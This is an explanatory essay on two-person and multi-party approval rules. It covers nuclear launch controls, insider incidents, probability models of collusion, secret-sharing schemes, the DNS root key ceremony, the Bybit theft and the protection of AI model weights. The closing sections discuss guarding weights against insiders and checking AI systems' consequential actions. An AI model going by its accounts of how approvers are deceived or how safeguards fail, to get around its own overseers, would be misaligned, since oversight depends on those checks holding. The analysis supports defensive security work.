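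It is hard to tell from these figures whether the program worked well. A high removal rate could mean that the initial screening let in too many unsuitable people, or that supervisors were good at catching them later. The figures also do not support Abrams's conclusion that the nuclear forces had at least 1,900 unstable people at any one time in 1990. That number counts people removed over a year, many of whom had been careless or unmotivated rather than unstable. Nobody knows how many unreliable people the program missed, which is the more important number.

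Reliability screening has missed some dangerous insiders. Between July 1989 and January 1990, three men with links to the submarine base at Bangor, in Washington State, killed a total of seven people. All three had been certified as reliable. Two were fire-control technicians on missile submarines, so they belonged to the group that would carry out a launch order. One of the technicians, Shyam Drizpaul, drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and had claimed to be a trained assassin, but nobody had told his superiors.

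None of the three is known to have tried to misuse a nuclear weapon, but the murders show why a second person is needed even when everyone has been screened. The program may also be weakest when it matters most, since Abrams found that the Defense Department had come to describe it as a peacetime program whose procedures might be impractical in war.

The screening has changed since Abrams wrote, when the interview with each candidate was used to explain the program. He wanted the interview to assess emotional stability, which the Air Force now requires its certifying officials to judge.

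### The officer aboard B-59

The best-known story of one officer restraining another comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On October 27, 1962, American destroyers tracked the Soviet submarine B-59 in the western Atlantic and dropped small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, its batteries were running down, and the heat inside was close to unbearable.

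Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer aboard the submarine, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky then talked to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, calmed down, and decided to surface. Popular versions add that all three had to agree to fire and that only Arkhipov refused.

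Historians disagree about how close this came to a nuclear attack. Those who trust Orlov credit Arkhipov with preventing one. Others point out that the story depends heavily on Orlov's memory and that other veterans of the mission doubted it. Arkhipov later described a different moment of danger, after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired near it. The captain could easily have mistaken this for an attack.

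It is also unclear whether any rule required Arkhipov's consent. He was aboard because of his job in the brigade, not as one of the submarine's regular officers. If Orlov's account is right, Arkhipov was able to prevent disaster because he was a respected officer of the captain's own rank who happened to be there. A lieutenant might have found it much harder to argue with the captain.

### Where one insider was enough

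Some organizations considered a two-person rule after one trusted person was able to do great harm without anyone else's consent. These organizations can be roughly compared with the nuclear forces.

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States. At least 22 people fell ill and five died. Bunn and Sagan think the best evidence points to Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the Army's laboratory for infectious diseases, who apparently wanted to renew interest in the threat of anthrax and in his own work on a vaccine. Ivins died in 2008 before standing trial. A scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to determine where the spores came from.

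If Ivins was responsible, he didn't need an accomplice, because he could work alone in the laboratory at night. A two-person rule would have made this harder, and officials and scientists debated one. Opponents argued that it would expose a second person to dangerous germs for little benefit. A more basic problem is that an observer cannot see what is in a colleague's test tube. Stricter federal rules in 2012 required laboratories to assess the people who handled the most dangerous agents, but did not impose a general two-person rule.

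In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered computer systems for the National Security Agency, gave journalists a large collection of its secret files. His job let him copy them without a second person's approval. Within weeks, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for system administrators. In 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency had introduced two-person access to its data centers but had not consistently secured the equipment inside them.

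Requiring a second person's consent also offers less protection if someone else can use that person's credentials. According to an NSA memorandum that became public in 2014, a colleague typed his own password into Snowden's computer at Snowden's request, without realizing that Snowden could capture it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords.

A safeguard against outsiders enabled the Germanwings crash of March 24, 2015. After the hijackings of September 11, 2001, airlines had installed cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. When the captain of Flight 9525 left the cockpit, his co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and flew the plane into a mountain in the French Alps. All 150 people aboard died. A doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment for Lubitz two weeks earlier, but no one had told the airline.

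Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European aviation regulator recommended that two authorized people be in the cockpit at all times, as American airlines already required. A flight attendant would usually come in when one pilot left. In 2016 the regulator let airlines decide whether to keep the rule, and Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped it in 2017. Airlines argued that the rule created new risks, partly because the cockpit door was open more often.

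A flight attendant would not count as a second person under the US Air Force's rules for nuclear weapons, because most could not tell a wrong setting from a right one. But an attendant could have opened the door for the captain, which might have been enough to prevent the crash. Whether the cockpit rule was worth keeping depends on how often pilots try to crash their own planes and how much danger the extra door openings add. Both numbers are small and uncertain, so reasonable people could disagree.

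These cases show that screened and trusted people sometimes act when nobody else has to agree. They do not prove that two-person rules work, because none compares similar places with and without a rule. Nuclear forces recruit much the same kinds of people, as the murders at Bangor suggest, so their clean record is unlikely to be due to better people alone.

### Collusion and custodians

The Air Force can test directly whether one person can cast a launch vote or open a lock with half the combination, so evidence that the rules stop a lone junior insider does not have to come from history. However, no experiment can establish how likely two colleagues are to conspire.

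Bunn and Sagan found that conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the insider crimes in one database. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards, one of them a personal favorite, assassinated her together. In 1998, a group of insiders at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which might have been enough for a bomb. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts in countries that hold such material, nobody rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

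The 10 percent figure could be too high or too low for places with a two-person rule. Thieves can split the money, while two launch officers have no obvious reason to conspire. But a thief who can act alone has no reason to recruit anyone, whereas a two-person rule gives him a reason to find an accomplice, so conspiracies may make up a larger share of the crimes where such a rule is in force.

The Air Force has suspected a pair of insiders at least once. In 2008, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, it was investigating two officers at Minot who had allegedly taken home devices for detecting tampering in launch control centers after saying they had destroyed them. The devices were obsolete by then. If the allegation was true, the report of their destruction was false even though two people had made it.

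A two-person rule can fail even when both people are loyal, because outsiders can coerce them. At the Northern Bank in Belfast in 2004, two managers had to work together to open the vault. Thieves took both men's families hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part in the robbery, but a court acquitted him. Background checks cannot prevent coercion, since it works on honest people. A code held elsewhere gives more protection, because the kidnappers would also have to find and threaten whoever could release it.

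People in charge of a safeguard may be able to get around it without an accomplice. Guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites in one database that Bunn and Sagan cite. Robert Hanssen, who spied for Moscow from inside the FBI's counterintelligence staff, could search the bureau's records to see whether anyone was investigating him.

The Strategic Air Command had custody of the Minuteman locks and made them useless without stealing anything or breaking its own rules. The two-person rule could not have prevented this, because under it two launch officers check that each follows the procedure, and the procedure required both to leave the switches at zero.

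## How many approvers, and how independent

Two launch officers who follow the same faulty checklist protect against that fault no better than one officer would. The effect of adding an approver depends on how many approvers must agree and whether they fail independently. A simple model of a k-of-n rule, under which any *k* of *n* designated approvers can permit an action and fewer cannot, illustrates both factors.

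### Misuse and availability

Suppose that each approver is corrupt with probability *p*, independently of the others. Misuse then needs at least *k* corrupt approvers. Suppose also that each approver is reachable in time with probability *a*, so a legitimate action needs at least *k* reachable ones. One formula covers both. Writing *q* for either *p* or *a*, the chance of finding at least *k* such people among *n* is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of

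C(*n*, *j*) × *q*^*j* × (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *j*)

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*.

The table uses *p* = 0.01 and *a* = 0.9, which are round numbers for illustration and not estimates for any real force.

| Rule | Chance of misuse | Chance that a valid action can go ahead | Refusals that block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 1 in 100 | 90% | 1 |
| Two of two | 1 in 10,000 | 81% | 1 |
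| Two of three | 1 in 3,400 | 97.2% | 2 |
| Three of five | 1 in 100,000 | 99.1% | 3 |
| Four of five | 1 in 20 million | 91.9% | 2 |
| Five of five | 1 in 10 billion | 59.0% | 1 |

Adding a second approver makes misuse a hundred times less likely, but a valid order fails 19% of the time instead of 10%. This tradeoff is an example of the always/never dilemma. Requiring three of five approvers does better on both counts than requiring two of two, because misuse takes three conspirators, and a valid order can still go through with two approvers absent. But there are three more people to screen, train and keep on call.

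Bitcoin owners face a similar choice when they set up a wallet that requires *m* of *n* digital signatures to spend. Ray and Saraswathi (2025), in *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin*, make this choice by minimizing expected loss instead of copying a convention such as two of three. In their model, an owner who cannot produce enough signatures loses everything. If both the owner and a thief can produce enough, the owner loses everything half the time. They find that making signatures harder to steal, or easier for the owner to keep, justifies a higher threshold. A strict rule does little harm when the right people can nearly always meet it. In the table's terms, if each approver were reachable 99% of the time, even five of five would work 95% of the time.

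Their model describes a rule only by the fraction *m*/*n*, so two of three and four of six count as the same. With the probabilities above, misuse is about 2,000 times less likely under four of six than under two of three, and availability is slightly higher. The model is therefore more useful for deciding which way to adjust a rule than for choosing one.

Approvers also don't have to be alike. *Asynchronous Authentication* (2023), which also concerns wallets, adds some weak credentials to a set of ordinary ones. The weak ones have a 30% chance of being lost but never leak. The best rule then accepts either a majority of the ordinary credentials or any single weak one. By analogy, an organization could let someone who is often out of reach but impossible to corrupt approve an action alone, though it would be hard to know that nobody could corrupt them.

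### Starting and stopping

An action fails once *n* − *k* + 1 approvers refuse, because fewer than *k* are then left to consent. Raising *k* therefore makes an action easier to block as well as harder to start. If each of five approvers has a 1% chance of being corrupt, at least one is corrupt about 5% of the time, and a unanimous rule gives that person a veto.

Letting a few approvers block a missile launch may be acceptable in peacetime, but letting them block a stop command is dangerous because the harm continues. If four of five approvers must agree to halt a process, two who are corrupt, asleep or out of reach can keep it running.

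If *k* of the *n* approvers are corrupt and start an action they should not, they will refuse to stop it. A stop command must therefore require at most *n* − *k* consents, the number of approvers left. Under a three-of-five rule, that is two. Under a two-of-two rule, no approvers are left, so someone outside the pair must be able to stop the action.

One person should often be enough to stop an action, as with the emergency brake on a train. But one saboteur can then halt valid actions too. The Minuteman override that Wiese describes is a compromise, because one crew's objection delays a launch but does not decide whether it happens. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as in cutting the power to a hospital, a stop command may need a second person's consent.

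Honest approvers face the same trade-off, because they make mistakes. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares organizations in which two people must both approve a project with organizations in which either can. If each person independently approves a project with probability *g*, both approve it with probability *g*², and at least one does with probability *g*(2 − *g*). If each approves 90% of good projects and 10% of bad ones, requiring both approvals accepts 81% of the good projects and 1% of the bad, while requiring only one accepts 99% of the good and 19% of the bad. The better rule depends on how common bad projects are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) extends the analysis to committees and includes the cost of evaluating each project, which is a reason not to keep adding members.

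### One cause, every approver

The probabilities in the table come from multiplying the approvers' individual probabilities, which is valid only if the approvers fail independently. Suppose there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a common cause corrupts all of them at once. The risk of misuse becomes 0.001 plus 0.999 times the earlier figure. For three of five, it rises about a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 990. For two of two, it rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 910, and for five of five, it becomes 1 in 1,000.

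Moving from two of two to three of five now reduces the risk by only about 8%, while halving the chance of the common cause would reduce it by almost half. Once a group has two or three approvers, looking for what they have in common is usually more useful than recruiting another.

Approvers may be correlated because they share a boss, a piece of software or a mistaken belief. In 1991, two of the three holders of Soviet nuclear briefcases belonged to the same ministry. In the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the same compromised software misled several approvers. Approvers are also linked because people who rely on others to check tend to slack off, which *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, illustrates with the Minot flight.

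Corruption among approvers can also be partly correlated. In the database that Bunn and Sagan cited, conspiracies made up about 10% of insider crimes. If a corrupt launch officer's partner had a one-in-ten chance of also being corrupt, the risk under a two-of-two rule would be 1 in 1,000, ten times the risk if the two were independent.

A common cause can also make approvers unavailable. If there is a 5% chance that an attack cuts off every approver at once, no choice of *k* and *n* can raise availability above 95%.

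Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply this to the approval of consequential actions by AI systems. They argue that several checks give little assurance if they share a model, a data source or a mistaken assumption, and that actions with worse potential consequences need authorization with fewer shared ways to fail. They leave open the hard part, which is how to measure those shared weaknesses.

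### When more guards make a site less safe

Adding approvers may do harm. Scott Sagan made this argument about extra people in his 2004 article, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*. Nuclear sites in the United States were adding guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and he warned that this could increase the risks it was supposed to reduce.

Sagan gave three reasons why adding guards may not improve security. Every new guard might be an insider, and one insider can sometimes disable the whole force, which is a common-cause failure. Guards may also pay less attention when they expect colleagues to do the work, which he called social shirking. And people who feel well protected may "overcompensate" by taking more risks. Permissive action links may have had this effect, since generals came to support them partly because the locks let them keep weapons closer to the front.

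Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that guards affect one another's performance, and added that guards on overtime get tired and that a site hiring in a hurry may skimp on background checks. But he showed how much the conclusion depended on assumed numbers. To illustrate shirking, Sagan had supposed that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards' chances of success are otherwise independent, two guards together are 84% effective, three are 83% effective, five are 56% effective and six are 0% effective.

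Bunn kept the 15% but made it proportional, so that each additional guard multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and slowly declines. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100% and stays there. He thought the proportional version more plausible because many sites employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently don't find that each guard becomes worthless after the first handful.

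Larger forces also have advantages that Sagan's examples left out. Some guards at American nuclear power plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay if there were more of them. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could decide the fight, while one among twenty probably could not. A very small force may not have enough people for a two-person rule. According to Bunn, Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

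Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common-cause failures could make added guards counterproductive. Shirking made the effect worse, but overcompensation did not. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how strong it is at a real site.

Bunn proposed measuring the effects in mock attacks, though he recognized that guards who know they are being tested are unlikely to shirk. In CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), a panel discussion at Stanford, Sagan recalled that he and Bunn later worked together on insider threats, partly because this exchange had shown them how little good evidence there was.

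Shirking is probably a bigger problem for approvers than for guards. Signing a form takes seconds, and the fifth signer can see that four others have already approved. An organization could reduce the temptation to shirk by hiding each approver's decision until all have decided.

### Holding a piece and checking a colleague

Shirking also matters less when the action requires something the approver holds, such as half of a combination. An approver who only checks a colleague's work adds protection only by noticing a problem and objecting.

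Suppose the person doing the work and the person checking it each have the usual 1% chance of being corrupt, independently of each other. An honest checker notices half of wrong acts and objects to 80% of those he notices, so he stops 40% of wrong acts. The risk of misuse falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 165. If he instead held a piece needed to do the work, and never gave it up improperly while honest, the risk would be 1 in 10,000. A checker without such a piece would have to stop every wrong act while honest to reduce the risk as much.

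Requiring the missing piece costs some availability, though, because a valid action has to wait if its holder is asleep.

Giving each approver an essential piece helps only if they consider the request before handing the piece over. The k-of-n figures assume that honest approvers always refuse improper requests. If each honest approver instead has an independent 10% chance of being fooled, a false request gets three consents out of five about once in 90 attempts, compared with once in 100,000 if only corrupt approvers consent. Deception can therefore be a far greater risk than bribery, even when the pieces are held by five separate people.

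### Sharing a secret

Physical locks become unmanageable for larger groups. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open but each of the other six can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

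Shamir, a computer scientist, used algebra instead of locks. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. Someone can therefore encode a secret in a line and give each participant one point on it.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person setting up the scheme, usually called the dealer, picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 5 + 3*x*. All arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The line gives 8 at *x* = 1, 11 at *x* = 2, which becomes 0, and 14 at *x* = 3, which becomes 3. The three people receive the shares 8, 0 and 3, along with their values of *x*.

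If the first two people meet, they see the line go from 8 to 0 in one step. The difference is −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from *x* = 1 to *x* = 0 gives 8 − 3 = 5, the secret. Any other pair can also recover the secret.

The first person knows only that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 1, the slope would be 7, and so on through all eleven possibilities, each equally likely. His share therefore tells him nothing about the secret. Cutting a code in half is weaker, because someone who holds two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try instead of 10,000. Real schemes use a very large prime number in place of 11, so guessing the secret is hopeless.

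To require three people, the dealer uses a parabola, because three points determine one. To require *k* people, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. For safekeeping, Shamir recommended issuing *n* = 2*k* − 1 shares, such as five when three are required. The owner can then recover the secret after losing *k* − 1 shares, and a thief who steals *k* − 1 shares learns nothing about it. The dealer can also issue new shares of the same secret by drawing a new curve through it. A thief who steals shares slowly over the years then cannot combine old ones with new ones.

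Secret sharing leaves some single points of failure. Once people have combined their shares, whoever holds the rebuilt secret can act alone. Shamir's example was a machine for signing company checks that would rebuild the signature key from three executives' cards and destroy it after use, but everyone has to trust the machine. They also have to trust the dealer, who knows the secret and every share. Ingemarsson and Simmons, in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, called the existing schemes "autocratic" for this reason and offered a way to set one up without a trusted dealer.

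A participant can also lie. If the second person in the example reports 1 instead of 0, the pair will calculate a secret of 4, and the other person may not know that anything is wrong. Brickell and Stinson's *The Detection of Cheaters in Threshold Schemes* describes a scheme in which an honest participant can detect and identify the cheater with high probability.

### Simmons on shared control

Sandia mathematician Gus Simmons led the group that developed the first permissive action link, according to Sandia Lab News' *Gus Simmons*. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) presents secret sharing as a generalization of the two-person rule. Engineers protect against a machine's failure by adding a spare, but a person's failure may be deliberate and hidden, so the usual protection is to require other people to agree.

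Simmons thought that real organizations needed more than a plain k-of-n rule. A treaty, for example, might require consent from two members of an American team and two members of a Russian one. Under a plain four-of-eight rule with four people on each team, either government could order its whole team to consent and then act alone. Simmons's "compartmented" schemes prevent this because additional Americans cannot substitute for a missing Russian. The schemes protect against common causes of failure if the designer knows in advance which people are likely to fail together.

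Approvers may also differ in rank. If a bank lets any two vice presidents or any three senior tellers open a vault, one vice president and two senior tellers should also be able to open it. Shamir suggested giving senior people more shares, but Simmons objected that this makes them responsible for the most secret information. Even one share can be too much to memorize, since a secure share might be 20 random characters long.

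His alternative gives everyone a single share of the same size, and how much a share counts depends on how it relates to the others. *Nuclear Command and Control* illustrates this with an imaginary British rule for use after a prime minister's assassination. The secret code is a point on an axis in three-dimensional space. A dealer draws a random line through that point and gives each cabinet minister a different point on the line, so any two ministers can find the code. The dealer then chooses a random plane containing the line and gives each general a point on the plane. Three generals, or one minister and two generals, can reconstruct the plane and find where it crosses the axis.

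In *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons specifies each of these schemes by listing the groups that may act and the greatest acceptable chance that any other group succeeds. A designer can use mathematics to make that chance as small as they like, but this does not affect the risk that an authorized group is corrupt, which is the risk estimated in the k-of-n table.

In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons also considered how a commander could delegate authority without giving it away too early. He imagined a missile battery with twelve officers. Normally, only their superior should be able to enable a launch, but an enemy might destroy the superior's headquarters before the superior could send a code. Enabling the missiles in advance would avoid that danger, but they would then be enabled when a mistake was most likely.

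In his scheme, all twelve officers receive their shares in peacetime, when couriers and time are available. Even if all twelve pool their shares, they learn nothing about the launch code. In a crisis, the superior sends one more piece, and any two officers can then launch.

That last step gives up a lot of protection. If each of twelve officers has a 1% chance of being corrupt, at least two are corrupt about once in 160 cases, which is not much better than trusting one person. A large *n* with a small *k* suits a battery that expects casualties, but it also gives a plotter many possible partners. The scheme is therefore much safer if the superior sends the missing piece as late as possible and can revoke the delegation.

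Taking back delegated authority requires rekeying, as with permissive action links. In Simmons's scheme, the launch code and the activating piece both change after every delegation, even if no one used the authority, while the officers keep their shares. Simmons later worked on a harder case, in which a president wants to relock the remaining weapons after some have exploded, but he told Sandia Lab News that he had been unsuccessful.

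## Multi-party approval in computer systems and AI companies

A computer can hold a command until a second person approves it, or require a secret key that is split among several people. Americans usually call this dual authorization. It is control AC-3(2) in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalog of safeguards that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies. Many companies use the catalog too.

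NIST's control requires an organization to enforce dual authorization for whichever privileged commands and other actions it chooses. Privileged commands are those that ordinary users cannot give, such as commands that change who has access to a system. NIST links the control to others on backups and on wiping storage media, where a single command can permanently destroy data. Because the organization chooses which actions to cover, it can comply with the control while leaving out the most important command.

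NIST adds two warnings. The first is that the two approvers may collude, so organizations should consider rotating the duty. Rotation makes it harder for two people to get to know each other well enough to conspire, but it does little against conspirators who can wait until they are paired. Suppose two of ten administrators are willing to conspire. If managers pair everyone at random once, the two have a 1-in-9 chance of becoming partners. If managers draw new pairs every day, the two have a 97% chance of being partners at least once in thirty days.

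The other warning is that requiring a second approval can be risky when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. A separate control, AC-3(10), lets designated people override access controls in defined circumstances, such as a threat to human life, as long as the system records the override. This is reasonable if others can reverse the action or punish its misuse, but it is a poor substitute for consent if the action is irreversible, because the record only helps afterwards.

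### Signing the internet's root key

Computers use a directory called the Domain Name System to turn a name such as example.org into a numerical address. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged an entry, and each signature depends on a key that another key has signed, in a chain that ends at a single root key. Someone who stole the root key could sign false entries that computers would accept as genuine, but would also need a way to deliver them.

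ICANN, a nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through its IANA staff. The company Verisign maintains the top level of the directory and signs its contents with its own key. ICANN uses the root key mainly to sign Verisign's keys, at a ceremony held four times a year at one of two sites in the United States.

The key is inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that never connects to a network and can destroy its contents if it detects interference. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate it. The officers must come from separate organizations and have no affiliation with ICANN or Verisign. If each officer independently had a 1% chance of being corrupt, at least three would be corrupt about once in 29,000 cases. If each independently had a 90% chance of being able to attend,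 at least three could attend 99.98% of the time. According to its *Key Ceremony Roles*, IANA tries to have a fourth officer at every ceremony in case one cannot complete the task.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the steps:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness, both trained staff, enter the safe room together. Neither may be alone there or in the ceremony room next to it, so a second pair of staff stays in the ceremony room.
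2. One safe controller opens a safe containing the security module. Another opens a second safe, which contains the officers' deposit boxes. Nobody may serve as controller for both safes, and IANA changes the combination whenever a controller is replaced.
3. Each deposit box needs two keys, one from the administrator and one from the crypto officer. Inside is the officer's smartcard, in a tamper-evident bag.
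4. The participants check the file that Verisign wants signed. One method is for a Verisign representative whom they know to read out the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
5. Three officers' cards go into the module one at a time. It signs the file, and staff deactivate it. The officers must stay for as long as it is active.

Every smartcard has the same PIN, which IANA publishes in its policy. This creates little risk, unlike the row of zeros on the Minuteman missiles, because staff still need three cards and cannot open the boxes that hold them without the officers' keys.

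A ceremony produces enough signatures for about three months, each valid for 21 days, so Verisign will eventually need another quorum to keep operating. IANA schedules ceremonies at least 33 days before the new signatures are needed, which leaves time for delays. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), an article by one of the key holders, a failed safe lock once caused a two-day delay. The conflict between "always" and "never" is much milder here than for a missile crew, which could not wait two days for a code.

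The officers can also approve the reversal of a key change in advance. On October 11, 2026, ICANN replaced the root key. It reported that the change had gone as planned and that it was looking into reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain name registry. ICANN can go back to the old key until it revokes that key, which it plans to do in January 2027. At the next ceremony, on November 12, the participants signed several versions of the coming quarter's files. The logs published with IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* include one version for continuing the change, one for staying at the current stage and two for reversing it. ICANN would therefore not need to assemble three officers at short notice to go back to the old key.

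The backups of the root key are encrypted copies kept in the equipment safes. IANA has used secret sharing to divide the key that decrypts them among seven other holders, any five of whom can rebuild it. The holders keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar places. Five holders who conspired would still need an encrypted copy from one of the sites.

The crypto officers have less control than their title suggests. As the key holder explains in APNIC's article, ICANN staff perform the signing while the officers watch. The staff can't use the key without the officers, who hold a piece needed to use it. But once the module is active, the officers can only guard against misuse by paying attention. IANA reduces this weakness by broadcasting the ceremony and publishing the script, the footage from three cameras and the computer logs, so outside experts can check for anything the officers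 missed.

In June 2026 IANA (2026) reported the root key's sixteenth consecutive audit without an exception. This is good evidence that staff follow the procedure, but it doesn't show whether the procedure would withstand a determined attack. The key holder also worries that a government order could keep foreign officers away from both sites, since both are in the United States. Having seven officers from separate organizations would not protect against this.

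### The Bybit theft

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large reserve in a cold wallet, one whose keys stay offline. Moving money out required digital signatures from at least three people. On February 21, 2025, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet but was actually a change that gave thieves control of the cold wallet. The thieves took more than $1.4 billion. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) calls this the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded and attributes it to Lazarus, a hacking group backed by North Korea.

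The thieves compromised the computer of a developer at the company that supplied the wallet's web interface, then altered the interface so that it misled Bybit's signers but worked normally for everyone else. The signers unknowingly approved the theft with genuine signatures, so the wallet carried out the transfer. The thieves did not need to corrupt a signer or break the cryptography.

Each signer also had a hardware device that could have revealed the problem. According to *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* in Communications of the ACM, the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. But Rivas and colleagues show that the details would have been hard to understand, because the important part was not in human-readable form. Bybit had also approved a legitimate operation of the same unusual type the month before. Careful signers might have caught the change,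 but a safeguard that depends on busy people decoding such data every time is badly designed. Rivas and colleagues recommend that designers assume people will approve things they have not understood.

Adding signers would have done little good if they had all relied on the same interface. *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, concludes that the signers probably had only one way of checking the transaction. It recommends a second check, using different software on a separate secure computer, with signers comparing the result character by character with the one on the hardware device. This check would be independent, but comparing long strings of characters is the kind of tedious task that the crews at Minot learned to skip.

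Rivas and colleagues suggest two remedies that depend less on people's patience. A separate internal program could check every transaction against the company's own rules before it went ahead. Bybit could also have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. The display would have been easier to read, and the wallet would have had no function that let signers give away control of it by mistake.

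The root key ceremony protects against this kind of deception by having Verisign's representative read out the hash from outside the signing system. If someone had replaced the file in transit, the two hashes would differ. But a match only proves that the file is the one Verisign sent. If someone had corrupted it at Verisign beforehand, the hashes would still match, and the participants would have to rely on the signing software's other checks.

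Approvers therefore need to know what a request will do and that it is the one they were supposed to receive. They should get this information from a source the requester does not control, which is harder when an AI system writes the summary they read.

### Why model weights need guarding

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model, remove its safeguards and use it where the developer cannot monitor it. Officials can change a PAL code after it leaks, but a developer cannot take back or disable a copied model.

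The model file may become more valuable as AI takes over more AI research. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) consider a company that is close to fully automating its research. A rival state that stole that company's model could use it to build better ones.

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a report on securing model weights that defined five security levels by the attackers each should withstand. Level 1 should withstand amateurs, level 2 professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the leading state hacking organizations, and level 5 their highest-priority operations. RAND urged companies to keep all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, and set up programs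 against insider threats.

The SL5 draft sets out specific requirements for security level 5, the highest level. A nonprofit task force published it in March 2026 after consulting people from AI companies and government. The task force wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft is not binding, and it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

It builds on NIST's catalog, so it includes AC-3(2), and it recommends requiring the two approvals mainly for operations on the most sensitive models and on the cryptographic keys that protect them. At least one of the two people approving an operation on the weights must be a custodian, the highest of five grades of staff. Software should enforce the rule, either by requiring both approvals or by splitting a key between the approvers.

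The draft also has a physical two-person rule, which requires two authorized people to be present at all times in the secure areas that contain the weights. Only custodians may enter unescorted, and a custodian must stay with anyone else, including vendors and employees one grade lower. This is close to a no-lone zone, but unlike the Air Force, the draft does not require each person to know the work well enough to recognize a wrong step.

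Custodians complete a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company interviews them and people who know them, and screens them again every 13 months. But a private company cannot search government records or investigate people as a government can. Thiergart and colleagues give this as a reason for dual authorization, since the company is less sure of each individual. Even the military's reliability program missed the three killers at Bangor, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can ever be good enough for level 5.

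Two people cannot approve every use of the weights, because the computers that run a popular model read them continuously. The draft instead allows only code that has passed testing and carries a valid digital signature to run where the weights are, and it bars anyone from writing and running code there interactively. This makes approval of the code the important consent. If one person could sign new code alone, the two-person rule for the weights would give much less protection.

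The draft also includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the area where the weights are, which would protect them even if both approvers were corrupt. At one megabit per second, for example, copying a one-terabyte file would take about three months, which gives the company time to notice. The limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave.

Data sent between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other. This applies the two-party rule to machines, and using different suppliers makes it less likely that one flaw defeats both devices.

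### What AI companies say they do

Among AI companies, Anthropic has been the most explicit about two-party control. In 2023 it recommended that nobody at a leading AI company have permanent access to critical systems, and that employees instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a reason. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it said it required two-party authorization for access to model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. It also limited how fast data could leave its secure systems. However, Anthropic did not claim that the security standard it was applying would stop sophisticated insiders, the people a two-person rule is mainly meant to stop.

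OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including model weights, required approval from more than one person. Google DeepMind's safety framework has used RAND's security levels since 2024 to recommend stronger security for models with more dangerous abilities, but these levels are general targets and do not specify who must approve what.

These statements show that two-party control has become an accepted practice for protecting weights, but they give much less detail about which commands it covers, who can change the list, or how often a second person refuses. Outsiders usually have to trust the companies' accounts, whereas anyone can watch a root key ceremony. A rule can also exist on paper without fully working in practice, as happened with the one the National Security Agency introduced after Snowden's leaks.

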